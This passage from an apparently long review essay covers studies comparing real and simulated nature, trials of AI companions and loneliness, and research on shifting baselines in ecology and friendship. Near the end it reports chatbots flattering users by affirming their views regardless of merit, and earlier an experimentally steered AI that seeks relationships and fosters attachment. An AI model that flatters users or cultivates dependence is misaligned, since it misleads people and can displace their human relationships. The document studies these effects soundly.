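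*An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart* (Browning, Shipley and colleagues, 2020) pooled six experiments that compared a natural setting with a simulation of the same place or a very similar one. Each experiment had 24 to 82 participants, for a total of 296, with an average age of 24. Two used ordinary screens and four used virtual reality headsets, for 5 to 40 minutes. All six used the same mood questionnaire before and after.

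Positive mood improved much more in the real settings. The difference was 0.87 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.20. This means the average person outdoors had a larger gain than about 81% of the people who saw a simulation. Negative mood, such as distress or irritability, generally fell in both settings. The difference was −0.28, with an interval from −0.62 to 0.06, so the settings may not have differed.

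Part of the large difference arose because positive mood fell during most of the simulations. The questionnaire counts feeling alert, active and attentive as positive mood, so someone who relaxed in front of a video of a lake could score lower afterwards without feeling worse. But some participants did feel unwell, including 19 of 26 in one headset study who had symptoms resembling motion sickness.

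None of the experiments stressed or tired people beforehand, so participants had little to recover from. People usually had to travel outdoors to reach the real setting, and that trip may have improved their mood before the comparison began. Participants also knew which condition they were in. Browning and colleagues considered the risk of bias unclear or high on most counts in four of the six studies. They rated the evidence moderate for positive mood and slight for negative mood.

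The meta-analysis doesn't show whether simulated nature is better than nothing, but one of its six experiments also had a group that received no intervention. According to *A systematic literature review and meta-analysis of virtual reality nature effects*, positive mood in that experiment rose outdoors, held steady with virtual nature and fell with no intervention. Positive mood followed the order that Kahn's argument requires, but other measures did not. Negative mood fell in all three groups, and virtual nature reduced stress, as measured on the skin, about as much as real nature did.

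Actual nature's advantage over digital nature is doubtful for stress in general. *The effects of digital nature and actual nature on stress reduction*, another meta-analysis, found that stress fell with both, with no significant difference between them. The large advantage for positive mood therefore can't be assumed to apply to every benefit of nature, although this result doesn't prove that the two work equally well, and the pooled studies varied in their risk of bias.

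### Newer trials

The largest recent experiment suggests that nature on a screen helps people recover. In *Psychophysiological recovery from viewing nature and urban settings*, Van den Berg, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) repeated an influential 1991 study in ten laboratories, with 959 participants. Participants watched ten minutes of industrial accidents, then a randomly assigned ten-minute video of a natural setting, a pedestrian area or traffic. On a five-point scale, positive feelings recovered by 0.88 points after nature, 0.59 after the pedestrian area and 0.46 after traffic. Anger also fell more after nature than after traffic, but fear and sadness did not fall more.

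The physical results were weaker. Two measures of the body's stress response showed no advantage for nature. Two measures of its calming response showed an advantage for the forest video but not the stream video, perhaps because the water was loud. The experiment included neither a blank wall nor a real forest, so it shows that a forest on a screen is better than a street on a screen but doesn't establish either half of Kahn's ranking.

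*Brief virtual nature exposure and acute stress* (Steininger, Nitschke and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust people's own accounts of what helps them. In the study, 164 adults took a stress test that combined ice-cold water with mental arithmetic, and were randomly assigned to watch a video of either a lakeside scene or an animated office before or after it. At the end, those who had seen the lake rated their video as clearly more helpful. But their stress ratings during the experiment, heart rates and levels of the stress hormone cortisol showed no significant benefit, though the study was too small to rule out a small or moderate one. If people can be wrong about whether a ten-minute video helped them, they could also be wrong about a chatbot, and a survey asking users whether it helps them would not reveal the error.

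A trial from Taiwan found a smaller difference between real and virtual nature than the 2020 meta-analysis did. In *Effects of a Virtual Reality–Based Natural Environment Intervention on Attention and Mood*, Chou, Lin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 120 people aged 65 and over to sit for 20 minutes in a park, watch the same park through a headset or sit in an urban area. Relative to the urban group, positive mood improved by 3.9 points in the real park and 2.8 in the virtual one, and the intervals overlapped heavily. Only the virtual park produced a significant gain on a digit-memory test. However, positive mood barely rose in either park group. Most of the difference came from a 2.4-point fall in the urban group, so the result again depended largely on the choice of comparison group.

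Research on pain also provides evidence that simulated nature is better than nothing. The University of Vienna's *Nature exposure is associated with reduced self-reported pain* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 62 studies with 4,439 participants, in which people exposed to nature reported small to moderate reductions in pain. The exposures ranged from pictures to virtual reality. Some studies compared nature with no stimulation, and others compared it with closely matched scenes of something else.

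### Whether the comparison extends to chatbots

These experiments are relevant to AI companions only if simulated nature falls short for a reason that also applies to chatbots. If the plasma screen failed because it gave no daylight, the result is irrelevant to conversation. If it failed because it lacked depth and detail, better technology should fix this, and a text chatbot may not have the problem at all, since friends text each other too. But if it failed because people knew it wasn't real, chatbots could fall short in the same way however well they write. The window experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Conversation is easier to study because researchers can keep the words the same and change only whether people believe a person wrote them.

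A chatbot also has at least four features that a view on a screen lacks:

- It answers. Much of what people want from company is a response to what they have just said. In the Robovie study, 90 children spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot that talked with them, and most thought it could be a friend, offer comfort and be trusted with secrets. A researcher controlled that robot remotely, whereas a chatbot needs nobody behind it. Interaction may matter even for nature: *Effects of Digital Nature Interventions on Positive Psychological Outcomes*, a review, links interactive virtual reality to a stronger sense of connection than flat video.
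- It can remember. A view has no history with the person looking at it, and most of the nature experiments lasted less than an hour. Friendships develop over months, so such short experiments can't show whether a chatbot comes closer to friendship with time or falls further behind.
- It adapts to its user. This could make it more helpful than any screen. If Kahn is right about live animals, it could also remove part of what makes company valuable, which is that other people have needs of their own.
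- It improves each year. A trial of a chatbot tests one version, which its maker may have replaced by the time the results appear. More advanced technology isn't always better for people, though, as the headset studies show.

Together, these features make it likely that a chatbot gives people more of what they want from company than a screen gives them of what they want from nature. This both eases and adds to the worry about AI companions, because people lose less when a better substitute replaces a friend but are also more likely to let that happen.

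"Better than nothing, worse than the real thing" is also harder to define for company than for nature. The plasma screen and the window showed the same scene, but a chatbot has no human original to compare it with. The real thing could be a close friend, a stranger or a relative who always argues, and some human company is worse than none. "Nothing" could mean reading a novel or writing in a diary. The ranking may depend on the outcome, as it does for nature. A chatbot might improve someone's mood for an hour as well as a friend would, but be no help when that person needs a lift to the hospital.

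Suppose researchers settled on one outcome and one comparison, and scored an hour alone as 0, an hour of human company as 1 and an hour with an AI companion as s. If a share p of the hours with the AI replaces human company and the rest replaces time alone, the average effect of an hour with the AI is (1 − p)s + p(s − 1), or s − p. An AI companion that scored 0.6 would do good on balance if 30% of the hours spent with it replaced human company, and harm if 80% did.

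To tell whether AI companions leave people better or worse off, researchers therefore need to estimate both s and how much human company the AI displaces. Knowing only that s lies between 0 and 1 isn't enough. Even with both estimates, the formula gives the hundredth hour with a chatbot the same value as the first, and it leaves out the effect on friends.

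## Checking whether AI company gives less than human company

An AI companion can look helpful or useless in a trial depending on what the comparison group does. If that group does nothing, the trial shows whether the AI is better than time alone. If the group writes in a diary or watches a video, the AI has to do more than help people put feelings into words or keep them occupied. If the group talks to a stranger, the trial shows whether the company has to be human. A close friend would be the most relevant comparison for the worry about displacement, since users might stop calling their friends, but none of the main trials used one.

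### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) made several of these comparisons in one experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. Online workers spent 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the AI and by 7.1 with the human stranger. The intervals below are rough calculations from the paper's averages and test statistics.

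| AI companion compared with | Change in loneliness in that group | Advantage of the AI | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +4.9 | 11.7 | 7 to 16 |
| Watching YouTube | −3.1 | 3.7 | −1 to 8 |
| Chatting with a stranger | −7.1 | −0.3 | −7 to 6 |

The same 15 minutes with the same chatbot therefore looks like a large benefit, a doubtful one or none at all. The last row doesn't prove that the AI was as good as a person. With 54 people in one group and 46 in the other, the result doesn't rule out that the stranger was about twice as effective.

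The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits, mostly for misunderstanding the survey's questions, but the results held when they included those people.

A fifth group chatted with the AI after being told it was a person, which bears on whether simulations fall short because people know they aren't real. Only 37% of the group believed this. Loneliness fell by 9.9 points among the 32 believers whose data the researchers analyzed, compared with 6.8 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI. But this difference could easily be due to chance, and the believers were a self-selected minority who had started out lonelier, so their loneliness had more room to drop.

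### Two weeks with a stranger, a chatbot or a diary

The best evidence that human company does more comes from a University of British Columbia experiment, which UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes. The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted a fellow first-year student they didn't know. Another texted Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. The third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All the students filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

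Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the drop in the peer group was statistically significant. Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were texting a person or the chatbot, Sam, so the difference doesn't seem to be due to effort. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so it wasn't due to a lack of warmth either, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li thinks the difference may come from the chance to give support as well as receive it. The results fit this explanation, but the trial didn't test it because it didn't vary how much support the students could give.

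Texting a peer also gave both students in a pair someone to talk to, whereas a conversation with Sam could make only one person less lonely.

These two experiments give very different values for s, the worth of an hour with an AI on a scale where time alone is 0 and human company is 1. In the 15-minute experiment, s is about 0.97 if doing nothing counts as 0 and about 0.91 if watching YouTube counts as 0. In the student trial, where the journal counts as 0, s is about zero. If s is 0.97, an AI companion would do good on balance unless it almost always replaced human company, but if s is zero, replacing any human company would be a net loss. All of these estimates are very imprecise, but the difference between them is large enough to take seriously.

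### How relief can fail to last

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt as soon as the conversation ended, while Li and colleagues looked for a change in loneliness over two weeks. A chatbot could do well on the first measure and badly on the second if its effect wears off.

A longer trial by De Freitas and colleagues suggests that this happens. For a week, 314 people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session, while 362 others only rated their loneliness once a day. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. But the group without a chatbot averaged between 33 and 37 on the three days for which the paper gives figures, so people seem to have started their sessions about as lonely as those who had no chatbot. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, so the chatbot doesn't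 explain that decline.

The journal version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) describes the benefit as "momentary reductions" in loneliness. De Freitas also writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the benefits did not accumulate from one session to the next. Nobody measured how people felt an hour or an evening later, so the relief could last minutes or most of a day.

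The student trial shows the same pattern. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, yet two weeks later they were no less lonely than the journal group. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else but shouldn't replace better food.

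The most likely explanation is that a good conversation changes how someone feels, while lasting loneliness depends more on who is in their life. After two weeks of texting someone on campus, a student has a new acquaintance who might suggest lunch, while a student who spent those weeks with Sam knows the same people as before.

Temporary relief is still valuable. A widower who dreads the evenings could benefit greatly from feeling better every evening, even if he is just as lonely the next afternoon. But AI companions will look better in a survey taken soon after a conversation than in one taken the next morning.

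### Trials that lasted for weeks

Several trials have assigned people to use AI for three or four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers friendships, support and belonging) or in how they thought the task had affected their relationships. Only 155 people completed the trial, so a simple comparison would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The trial is therefore evidence against a large effect in either direction, but it could easily have missed a small one.

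This trial's measures of wanting company and wanting someone to talk to are more informative. Replika users scored higher on both than the word-game players did after one week and after two, but not after three. Bloom's argument that AI companions remove the discomfort that makes people seek each other out would predict the opposite. However, the questions were about whether people wanted company "right now", so a higher score could also mean that Replika had left them wanting something it didn't provide.

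The other result is that people who thought of Replika as humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they didn't score differently on the social health scale. They may have been mistaken about the benefit, like the people who rated a nature video as helpful.

A much larger trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a randomly chosen group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), the study had 12,365 participants, and the AI group also spent less time with friends and family in person.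 The AI group still rated the conversations as pleasant.

The trial was designed to detect very small effects, so a statistically clear result could still be a minor one. The researchers' plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), called for a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which would make the average person in the AI group lonelier than about 52% of the control group.

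The second is the choice of comparison. According to the plan, daily conversations about personal matters might encourage people to dwell on their problems. If so, writing about those problems every day might have done the same harm, and a group assigned to keep a diary would have shown whether it did. Comparing AI use with life as usual also combines the effect of the conversations with the effect of giving up whatever people would otherwise have done with the time. The extra dinners eaten alone suggest that lost time with other people was part of the problem.

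The six-week trial cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* had the opposite result. That trial used a companion designed for wellness, whereas the French participants could use any general chatbot, so both results may be correct for the products tested.

Other trials compare one kind of AI use with another, which helps designers but is less useful here. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to nine versions of a daily task with ChatGPT. The versions differed in whether people typed or talked to one of two voices, and in whether the conversation was personal, impersonal or on any topic. Over 28 days, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialized slightly less. Since there was no comparison group without ChatGPT,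 the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and socialized less, but they had chosen how long to use it. The revised version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first version had reported small advantages for voice over text after adjusting for time spent. However, the voices led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time can undo the balance that random assignment creates.

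*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,532 people that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its user by adjusting the model's internal activity. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI less, but they showed growing signs of attachment to it and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. If people can want an AI companion more while enjoying it less, its popularity is poor evidence that it meets their need for company.

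### Objections to the comparison with people

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas objects that students in the trial's peer group met briefly in person before they began texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

How much the first objection matters depends on what researchers want to know. If they want to know what an exchange of messages does for people, the meeting spoils the comparison, because it could account for some or all of the 9%. But if they want to know what people give up when they choose a chatbot over a person, the possibility of meeting is part of the answer. The objection about memory seems weaker, because De Freitas and colleagues gave their companion a memory of earlier conversations in the week-long trial, and the relief still didn't build up.

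The models are also far behind what people can use at the end of 2026. The 15-minute experiment used a version of GPT-3, and Sam ran on GPT-4o mini. Better writing alone seems unlikely to change the result, since Sam already expressed more empathy than the students did. A natural voice, a memory that lasts for months or an AI that gets in touch first might make more difference. The French participants could choose from the chatbots available in 2026 and still became lonelier, but that trial didn't compare chatbots with human company, so it doesn't show whether newer models have narrowed the gap with people.

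First-year students are also unusual because they live among hundreds of other people looking for friends, which probably makes a random peer more valuable to them than a random stranger would be to a housebound 80-year-old. Dunn accepts that AI companions might help more isolated people. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But that decline alone is weak evidence that the chatbot helped, because loneliness also fell among the people in the week-long trial who had no chatbot.

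Perhaps the most serious objection is that people in trials didn't choose their companions. In one study that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships. Many people in trials may never form a bond as close as those Replika users did. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial, only 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing.

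In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it began to resemble their views of their own companions. An unfamiliar chatbot may therefore be a reasonable substitute for people's own companions in research on existing users. But the study measured how people saw the chatbot, which may not predict how much good it does them.

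### A fairer test

Researchers can't assign someone a close friend, but they could recruit pairs of friends who already talk every week and randomly assign each pair to one of four groups for three months. In the first group, the friends would talk as usual. In the second, one friend would talk to a current AI model during some of their usual conversation times, and in the third, that friend would spend those times alone. The fourth group would keep all their conversations with friends and add sessions with the AI. Comparing the first two groups would show what people lose when an AI replaces some of their conversations with a friend, and comparing the first with the fourth would show what they gain from adding the AI sessions.

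The AI should have a voice and a lasting memory, and its maker should agree not to change it during the trial. Participants should talk to their friends and the AI through the same channel, so that they don't compare a phone call with typing. People who have no close friend would need a separate trial that compares the AI with a stranger.

Researchers should measure loneliness right after each conversation, the next morning, at the end of the three months, and some months later. They should also count how often participants see other people and ask whether anyone helped them when they were ill or needed a lift. The other friend in each pair should answer the same questions, because that person loses a conversation too.

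Such a trial would need about 390 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Showing that an AI is as good as a friend is harder, because a small trial can miss a real difference. Researchers would need about 1,700 people per group to establish that the two were within 0.1 standard deviations of each other, compared with the 46 who chatted with a stranger in the 15-minute experiment.

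## Checking whether generations reset what counts as normal

The worry also depends on people's standard of connection falling along with their level of contact, and on the next generation starting from that lower standard. Most of the evidence that this can happen comes from research on fish, birds and forests. That research shows fairly well that younger people tend to know less about past conditions, but there is much less evidence on whether they are content with less.

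### What would count as proof

Many researchers judge such studies by a test that the conservation scientist Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed in 2009. Jones (2021) describes the test's two conditions in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis that reviews the field. The environment must have changed enough for people to perceive it, and people's beliefs about the change must differ in the way the theory predicts.

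The theory predicts different patterns for two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, everyone describes the present correctly, but older or more experienced people report more change than younger ones, who never saw or learned about the earlier conditions. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change forget what they saw and believe things were always as they are now, so their answers don't differ by age. Suppose the number of sparrows in a village has halved in 30 years. A 25-year-old newcomer who says there have always been about this many shows generational amnesia, while a 70-year-old lifelong resident who says the same shows personal amnesia.

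Without a record of the past, researchers can't tell whether younger people are unaware of a real decline or older people remember one that never happened. They also need to check what younger people know about birds today, because those who get that wrong too may just not be interested in birds.

Even a study that meets both conditions measures what people believe about the past, not what they regard as enough. The woman in the earlier example, whose dinners with friends fell from eight a month to two, may remember the eight and still think two is about right, in which case her standard would have shifted without any amnesia. A teenager who has no idea how often people used to meet may still want more company than she has. Tests for amnesia are therefore only indirect evidence of whether expectations have fallen, and the few studies that asked people what they wanted deserve extra weight.

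### Houston, the Gulf of California and Yorkshire

Kahn's interviews with children in Houston don't meet either of Papworth's conditions. Kahn and Batya Friedman asked first, third and fifth graders whether they knew about environmental problems, discussed them at home and did anything to help. They also asked about an imaginary case of someone polluting a waterway. But they didn't compare the children with older residents or with a record of how Houston's air and water had changed. Jones writes that the children tolerated more degradation than expected, which in effect compares them with the researchers. Children who understood pollution but overlooked it in their own city may have considered dirty air normal, or they may have thought pollution meant something more dramatic than the air outside.

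Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) compared generations by surveying 108 fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California. When asked which species and fishing sites had been depleted, the oldest fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as the youngest. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large fish had ever been common, although people who had caught them were still alive. *Shifting baseline syndrome*, a widely cited review (Soga and Gaston, 2018), confirms that the upper Gulf's fishery resources did decline, by 60% or more over 50 years.

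Some of this contrast would appear without any amnesia. Someone who has fished for 40 years has had more chances to make a record catch, and more time to watch a species disappear, than someone who has fished for five. But those extra years seem unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference. Jones objects that the study treated age as if it were experience, and doesn't count the study as confirmation in the thesis.

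Other fishing communities show similar differences. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* found that older fishers saw a steeper decline since 1970 than younger ones. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* found that 73% of older beach-net fishers in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, recognized that one species of shark was overfished, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. The beginners' belief is closer to what the theory describes than simple ignorance is, because they had mistaken the result of a decline for the natural state of the sea.

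Papworth and colleagues applied their test to three cases of their own, and only one passed. In a Yorkshire village, they compared residents' answers with bird census data and found that older residents were more aware of how bird numbers had changed over 20 years. Older, more experienced residents were also best at naming the three birds that used to be most common. Some people who thought nothing had changed named today's common birds as the common birds of the past, which suggests personal amnesia. The other two cases concerned people who hunt wild animals for meat in Central Africa, but Papworth and colleagues didn't have enough biological data to show whether the hunters' beliefs matched a real change.

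### British birds and the people who manage them

*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020), a larger British study, also compared people's answers with an independent record, in this case long-term bird counts. In it, 330 people judged how common ten bird species were at the time of the study and when they themselves were 18. Older people's answers about the past matched the counts better, even though a 60-year-old had to think back four decades and a 22-year-old only four years.

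That result is good evidence of an age difference, but it doesn't quite show generational amnesia. The 22-year-old was asked about a time she had lived through, so being born too late can't explain a wrong answer. She may never have paid much attention to birds. In a later analysis of British and Finnish data, Jones found that people who recognized more species, or had been birdwatching for longer, tended to judge abundance more accurately. Some of the age difference may therefore reflect interest and practice.

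According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), a few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they knew how common the birds were now but remembered no change. The magazine also reports that older people judged the declines of the house sparrow and the tree pipit more accurately and were more likely to support protecting them. This is one of the few findings that connect knowledge of the past with what people want done, but it is a correlation, and older people might care more about garden birds for other reasons.

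The most direct test of standards is *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (Jones, Turvey and Papworth, 2021). The researchers interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor birds, manage reserves or set targets in England. For six bird species, they asked how many birds there were, what the highest number had been and how many there should be. The last question is about as close as studies in this field come to measuring what people consider enough. Experience had no significant effect on any of the three answers, and the researchers calculated that any difference a larger sample might reveal would be too small to matter much in practice.

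Pauly's original essay was about professionals of this kind, so the result counts against his version of the idea, at least for English bird reserves. It may also support his remedy, since people who manage reserves can look up old counts. Most people have no such record of how often their grandparents saw friends. However, 44 interviews on six species are too few to show that professional standards never slip.

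### Two newer tests

*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) is a study of Qunli New Town in Harbin, China, where nature had declined and then partly recovered. The town replaced farmland, fishponds and marsh. According to official records, the river beside it had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The researchers asked people online 14 questions about past and present conditions and analyzed 1,018 responses.

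How long people had known Qunli predicted how much they knew about it, but their age did not. By the study's estimates, someone who came to know the area ten years later than an otherwise similar person would correctly answer about 21% fewer questions about its earlier conditions. So a 60-year-old newcomer could know less about the area's past than a 30-year-old who grew up there. Many studies use age as a stand-in for experience, which could hide a real effect or produce a misleading one in a city where people move around a lot.

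Most respondents correctly judged how green space, water quality and fish had changed, so the forgetting was far from complete. They also tended to say that everything had improved. Gao and colleagues interpret this as personal amnesia in people who had known the area before the recovery began in 2009, though some of them may have been thinking of recent years. People who had known the old town well knew less about the new one, which doesn't fit Papworth's requirement that everyone describe the present correctly. One 88-year-old retired engineer who had worked at a pumping plant there saw no reason to go back.

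For *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in two rural communities in northeastern Brazil, one beside a degraded forest and one beside a protected fragment. Participants said whether each of ten medicinal tree species had become more common, less common or neither since their childhood or first contact with it. Answers were expected to differ by age, but they did not differ significantly in either community. Some older groups did know more species than some younger ones.

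The researchers think that older people's teaching may have kept knowledge of the forest alive. That is possible, but the question didn't measure how much a tree species had declined. If a species had declined steadily for 60 years, a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old could both correctly answer "less common", although the older person had seen far more of the decline. The study had satellite data on forest loss but no counts of each species over time, so nobody could check the answers. Da Silva and colleagues call the study exploratory.

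### How strong the evidence is

In a thesis, Jones criticizes many studies for claiming to find shifting baseline syndrome without comparing people's beliefs with biological data. One study of coral reef scientists in Florida sensibly measured experience in hours spent diving, but it relied on the same scientists' testimony as evidence that the reefs had changed. If their memories were wrong, nothing in the study would have revealed the error. Da Silva and colleagues cite a review in which over half of the studies of plant knowledge reported age differences that could indicate a shifting baseline. But older people have had longer to learn about plants, so they would probably know more even if the forest had never changed.

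A few studies offer better evidence. Jones credits one from the Bolivian Amazon, in which researchers interviewed 300 adults in 13 villages and compared their answers with evidence of environmental change. Older people recognized more of the change. Together with the two British bird studies, this makes it reasonable to believe that generational amnesia occurs in some places. These studies don't show how common it is, and the negative results from Brazil and the English reserves suggest that it isn't inevitable.

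Official records can also be wrong or start too late, so people aren't always mistaken when they disagree with the records. The Harbin researchers describe their records as limited and relatively simple.

Sampling can hide an effect too. If everyone in a study is of similar age or has lived through a similar amount of change, any relationship between experience and belief will look weaker than it is. Jones estimates that such a sample may need to be up to 45% larger to have the same chance of detecting the relationship. A survey of university students would have this problem if it tested whether growing up with AI changes what people expect of friends.

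None of these studies estimates *a*, the weight people give their own childhood in the earlier model of generational loss. The researchers mostly asked people what used to be there. To estimate *a*, they would need to know what those people regard as normal, what they experienced as children, and what their parents regarded as normal.

### How a standard could reset

Kahn's usual explanation is that people form their sense of what is normal in childhood. Soga and Gaston illustrate the influence of personal experience with a study in north-central Arizona, where a century of preventing fires had made the pine forests much denser. Rural residents were less likely than others to support thinning the forest, and the researchers inferred that these residents had come to see a dense forest as healthy. But people who live beside a forest might also dislike having it deliberately burned, regardless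 of what they think a healthy forest looks like.

Jones retells a similar observation from Knepp, a Sussex estate whose owners turned farmland back into wilder country. Isabella Tree, who wrote a book about the estate, noticed that the oldest locals welcomed a landscape like that of their youth, while younger ones objected to losing the farmland they had grown up with. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates a generational standard better than most of the surveys do because it concerns what people wanted rather than what they could remember.

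Standards can also reset upward. In rural Scotland, local people passionately opposed turning moorland back into woodland, but a generation later they stopped the trees from being harvested. If people raised with more human contact came to see it as normal, the same process could help repair a loss.

Adults can also get used to worse conditions, a process called habituation. *Human adaptation to smog*, a 1982 study, compared recent arrivals in the Los Angeles area with long-term residents. The newcomers reported more irritation and breathing problems, and the long-term residents judged smog a less serious threat to their health. The long-term residents seem to have become less concerned about smog, but a blood test that exposed hemoglobin to oxidants showed no sign that their bodies had adapted to it.

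This resembles what we would expect to see in adults who slowly lose human contact, if the worry is right. But the study compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Those who suffered most from smog may have moved away, leaving residents who had never minded it much. Even residents who did get used to smog could still remember cleaner air and have just stopped thinking about it.

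Gradual change is also hard to notice because how large a change seems depends on the starting amount. Jones cites this finding from perception research, known as the Weber–Fechner law. Losing one of twelve monthly dinners with friends is a loss of 8%, while losing one of two is a loss of 50%. If the law applies to friendship, which nobody in this literature has tested, people with plenty of company would be the slowest to notice losing some of it. Memory may make this worse, because people tend to remember the past as more like the present than it was.

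The remaining mechanism is lost contact between old and young. Generations overlap for decades, so a child can learn from a grandparent what the river used to be like. The new standard becomes fixed only if these conversations stop or the child doesn't take them seriously. Soga and Gaston add that the process can reinforce itself, because people who accept a degraded environment have less reason to prevent further damage. Similarly, a club could close because too few people miss going.

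### Whether friendship is like a fish stock

People have many more ways to learn about past friendships than about past fish stocks. A child sees parents and grandparents with their friends, and novels and films often show people calling on each other unannounced. Human contact also varies widely within one town, so a teenager with few friends can usually see classmates who have more, whereas a fish that disappears from a bay is gone for everyone who fishes there. And as Bloom's argument about loneliness suggests, people may feel a lack of company directly, but they wouldn't miss the Gulf grouper without knowing it had once been there.

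These differences make a complete reset less likely for friendship, but living near older people doesn't always prevent one. Researchers interviewed people in fishing communities on the Yangtze about the baiji, a large, distinctive river dolphin that had probably become extinct. Younger people were significantly less likely to recognize it from a picture, although older neighbors had seen it and Jones describes the communities as having strong ties between generations. The older people may have had little reason to talk about the baiji once it was gone.

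The Brazilian medicinal trees may have fared better because people still used them, and many grew in small orchards near people's homes. People also use their knowledge of how to be a friend every day, which suggests that friendship is more like the trees than the dolphin. That protection would weaken if people practiced friendship less. Some parts of friendship are also more private, so children may see that their grandmother has friends without ever learning how many evenings a week she spent with them at 20.

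Books and films could remind people of an older standard, but they could also misrepresent it. In Harbin, people who got their local environmental information from state-run television knew less about the area's earlier condition. One bank clerk wrongly believed, from watching it, that the river had never been seriously polluted this century. Entertainment has no official line on friendship, but it may exaggerate how much time people used to spend together. Viewers could then either feel deprived or dismiss the portrayal as fiction.

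Kahn doubts that information can change a sense of normal formed early in life, and the same doubt applies to novels and films. A teenager could enjoy a film about inseparable friends without taking it as a guide to how many friends she should have. An older standard survives only if people apply it to their own lives.

Someone who was 20 when ChatGPT came out in 2022 could still be telling young people in the 2080s what life was like before it. But in the Gulf of California, young fishers stopped believing that large fish were ever common while the old fishers were still alive.

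## Checking whether AI use changes what people expect of each other

Very little research has directly tested whether AI changes what people expect of each other. The best experimental evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran five experiments with 3,075 people in early 2026. Their results suggest that one kind of AI makes people slightly harder to please, the opposite of what generational amnesia would do.

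### One conversation with a flattering AI

Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when agreement isn't warranted. When people ask for advice, chatbots are 49% more likely than humans to affirm their existing view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed one version of GPT-4o to support users' views and reasoning, and a neutral version to present several perspectives without taking sides. Because chatbots tend to flatter users even when not told to, the researchers added a step that removed validating remarks from the neutral version's replies.

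In the first experiment, people said they wanted understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but practical advice about equally from both. In the second, people discussed a personal problem with either the sycophantic AI or the neutral one. The sycophantic AI made them feel more understood and validated, but gave them no more useful information. It therefore provided more of what people usually go to friends and family for.

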